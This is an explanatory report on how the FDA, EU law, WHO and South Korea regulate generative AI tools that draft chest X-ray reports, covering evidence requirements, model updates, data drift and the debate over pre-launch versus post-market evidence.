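Text-only software can also be a device. The FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to check a recommendation when making an urgent decision, so software for such decisions fails the fourth condition. Software that gives recommendations to patients also meets the definition of a device, though the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for every low-risk product. General chatbots largely fall outside its oversight, according to MedTech Dive. Someone can upload an X-ray to one and get an interpretation that no regulator has assessed, which is a serious weakness of rules based on a company's stated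 purpose.

The FDA has no separate rules for generative AI devices yet. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

The paper starts from the problem that a generative model can receive and produce too many different things to test them all. The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. Developers would first run benchmarks covering ten areas, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, giving consistent answers to reworded questions and performing equally well across patient groups. They would then confirm the results by one or more of these methods:

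- tests on past patients' data
- silent running
- consultations with trained actors
- clinicians' review of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, so not every device would need a prospective study. The tests would cover the finished product as patients or doctors use it, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. Innolitics reports that the FDA also names contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions as problems with public benchmarks. A developer could not rely on MedQA under this approach, because it is contaminated and saturated to some degree and contains no images.

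Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers these methods reasonable but points out that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that determine the pass marks. For report drafting, someone must still decide how many missed pneumothoraces are acceptable.

### EU rules and WHO guidance

In the EU, a report-drafting tool needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence for the intended purpose and monitor the product after sale.

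The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI medical devices that need a notified body, which it classes as high-risk. It requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy, and hospitals will have to assign trained staff to oversee these systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply to AI devices in the meantime.

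The World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024, which advises governments and developers but doesn't authorise any product. WHO recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for health care, and that developers design them for well-defined tasks. It also calls for independent audits after release of models in large-scale use, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Publishing results goes further than a hospital's private monitoring because other hospitals could learn from the failures.

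### Generative products that interpret images

South Korea has authorised at least one generative product that interprets medical images. Kim (2026) reports that the company Deepnoid received approval in June 2026 for M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. It is meant to help interpret the image and is a Class 3 device, the second-highest of the country's four risk classes.

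Deepnoid ran a clinical trial before the approval. According to Asia Business Daily, the regulator accepted the trial plan in August 2025, and the trial was complete by 27 November. A trial of less than four months can compare reports or reading times, but it is too short to follow patients' health for long. The approval is therefore stronger evidence that the drafts met the regulator's standard than that they help patients recover faster or live longer.

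The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI by September 2026, but a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none was generative. Innolitics appears to disagree, as it describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having a language-model function supervised by clinicians. The disagreement may be about definitions, because Innolitics also describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Either way, UpDoc is not a precedent for AI that reads images, because it follows up patients between visits.

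Several US products come close to the line:

| Product | What it produces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Locations of suspected abnormalities | Cleared in the US |
| Qure.ai qXR-Detect | Highlighted and categorised findings | Cleared in the US |
| Cognita CXR | Draft report | US breakthrough designation |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft report | US breakthrough designation |
| Harrison.ai drafting software | Draft report | US breakthrough designation |
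| Deepnoid M4CXR | Draft report | Approved in South Korea |

DeepHealth's chest X-ray product shows that the type of output matters as well as the technology. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it uses a foundation model, a large model trained for many possible tasks. But it marks suspected abnormalities rather than writing a report, so testers can compare its marks with an answer key.

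A breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and priority in review, but the company still needs marketing authorisation to sell the product. Only 16% of devices with the designation have received that authorisation, according to the company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

The same announcement, from November 2026, reports that drafts reduced reading and reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test covering 14 serious findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when working alone. These results are promising, but they come from a company with an interest in them. The 63% figure doesn't show how often a radiologist would accept the correct finding, or how many false findings the drafts added.

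Some US hospitals already use unauthorised drafting tools in research, so a hospital's use of such a tool does not prove that a regulator has authorised it. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) describes studies approved by ethics boards at Radiology Partners practices and among Aidoc's customers. In June, Hartford HealthCare was also preparing to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units.

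### Models that change after testing

A test result applies to the version tested. Many medical products send data to a model that another company runs, and that company may change it without telling the hospital. An update can improve average accuracy and still cause new errors. Suppose the old version finds 180 of the 200 pneumothoraces in a hospital's test set and the new one finds 186. The new version may have found 16 that the old one missed while missing 10 that the old one found. Radiologists who had learned where the old version was weak might not expect the new mistakes.

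It is safest for the hospital to fix the model version in the contract, require notice of any change, and run the old and new versions on the same private test set before switching. The hospital should review every serious finding that the old version detected and the new one missed, even if the overall score improves. In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a test every night to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test would detect a large change quickly but could miss a problem with a type of X-ray absent from the test set.

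Open models such as MedGemma give developers more control, because nobody else can change the copy they run. But developers must also install corrections themselves, such as the July 2025 fix for a missing image marker.

In the US, companies can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Qure.ai has such a plan for its chest X-ray software, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. These plans suit changes that a company can predict and control, but it may be unable to do either when an outside supplier replaces the underlying model.

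The FDA has asked for ideas on how manufacturers should handle suppliers' updates. It has also suggested a voluntary file in which the developer of a foundation model could confidentially describe the model's design, training data and update commitments. Covington notes that the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate its finished product.

EU law could lead some manufacturers to postpone safer versions of their AI systems to avoid new requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect. A system generally keeps this exemption until its design changes significantly.

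Performance can also get worse when the model stays the same but the data it receives changes. This is called data drift, and it can happen when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or begins to treat older patients. Lenz points out that US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but drift involves no such change. Regular monitoring is the only protection against it.

### The dispute over how much evidence to require

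Delays harm patients, so using a tool that makes mistakes may still be better than leaving an X-ray unread for days. According to Edaily, Deepnoid presents M4CXR as a response to South Korea's shortage of radiologists and the concentration of services around Seoul. In the US, Harrison.ai cites research showing that waits for Medicare outpatient scan results roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

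Innolitics argues that large studies before launch can bankrupt a company and still test only one version of a model. It wants the FDA to accept more uncertainty at launch in exchange for closer monitoring, and the FDA is considering this. Innolitics helps companies obtain clearance, and its clients would save money under this approach. In Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and describes the 2026 delay as merely buying time.

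One objection to relying on monitoring after launch is that it finds many harms only after patients have suffered them. It also depends on someone doing the work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that suppliers should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". She welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. Large academic hospitals can check a supplier's claims themselves, but a small rural hospital may have neither the staff nor enough cases to do so. Weak evidence at launch would therefore put patients most at risk in some of the places the tools are supposed to help.

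Another difficulty with the argument from scarcity is that report-drafting tools rely on a radiologist to catch their errors, and the places with the greatest need may have none. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a pneumothorax, and a distant radiologist reads them three days later. A model with 75% sensitivity would flag 15 of the 20 at once. If the radiologist still reads every X-ray, those 15 patients benefit and the other five still wait three days. But if the clinic treats the model's "normal" as final, the other five may go home without treatment. Treating "normal" as final is a different intended use, and studies of radiologists checking drafts provide little evidence for it.

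Testing on past X-rays and running the model silently take weeks or months and expose no patient to treatment based on the model's errors, so skipping these steps to save time is hard to justify, even where doctors are scarce. A large randomised trial can take years, so there is a better case for allowing limited use before one is complete, provided that a doctor still reads every image and the hospital can withdraw the tool quickly.
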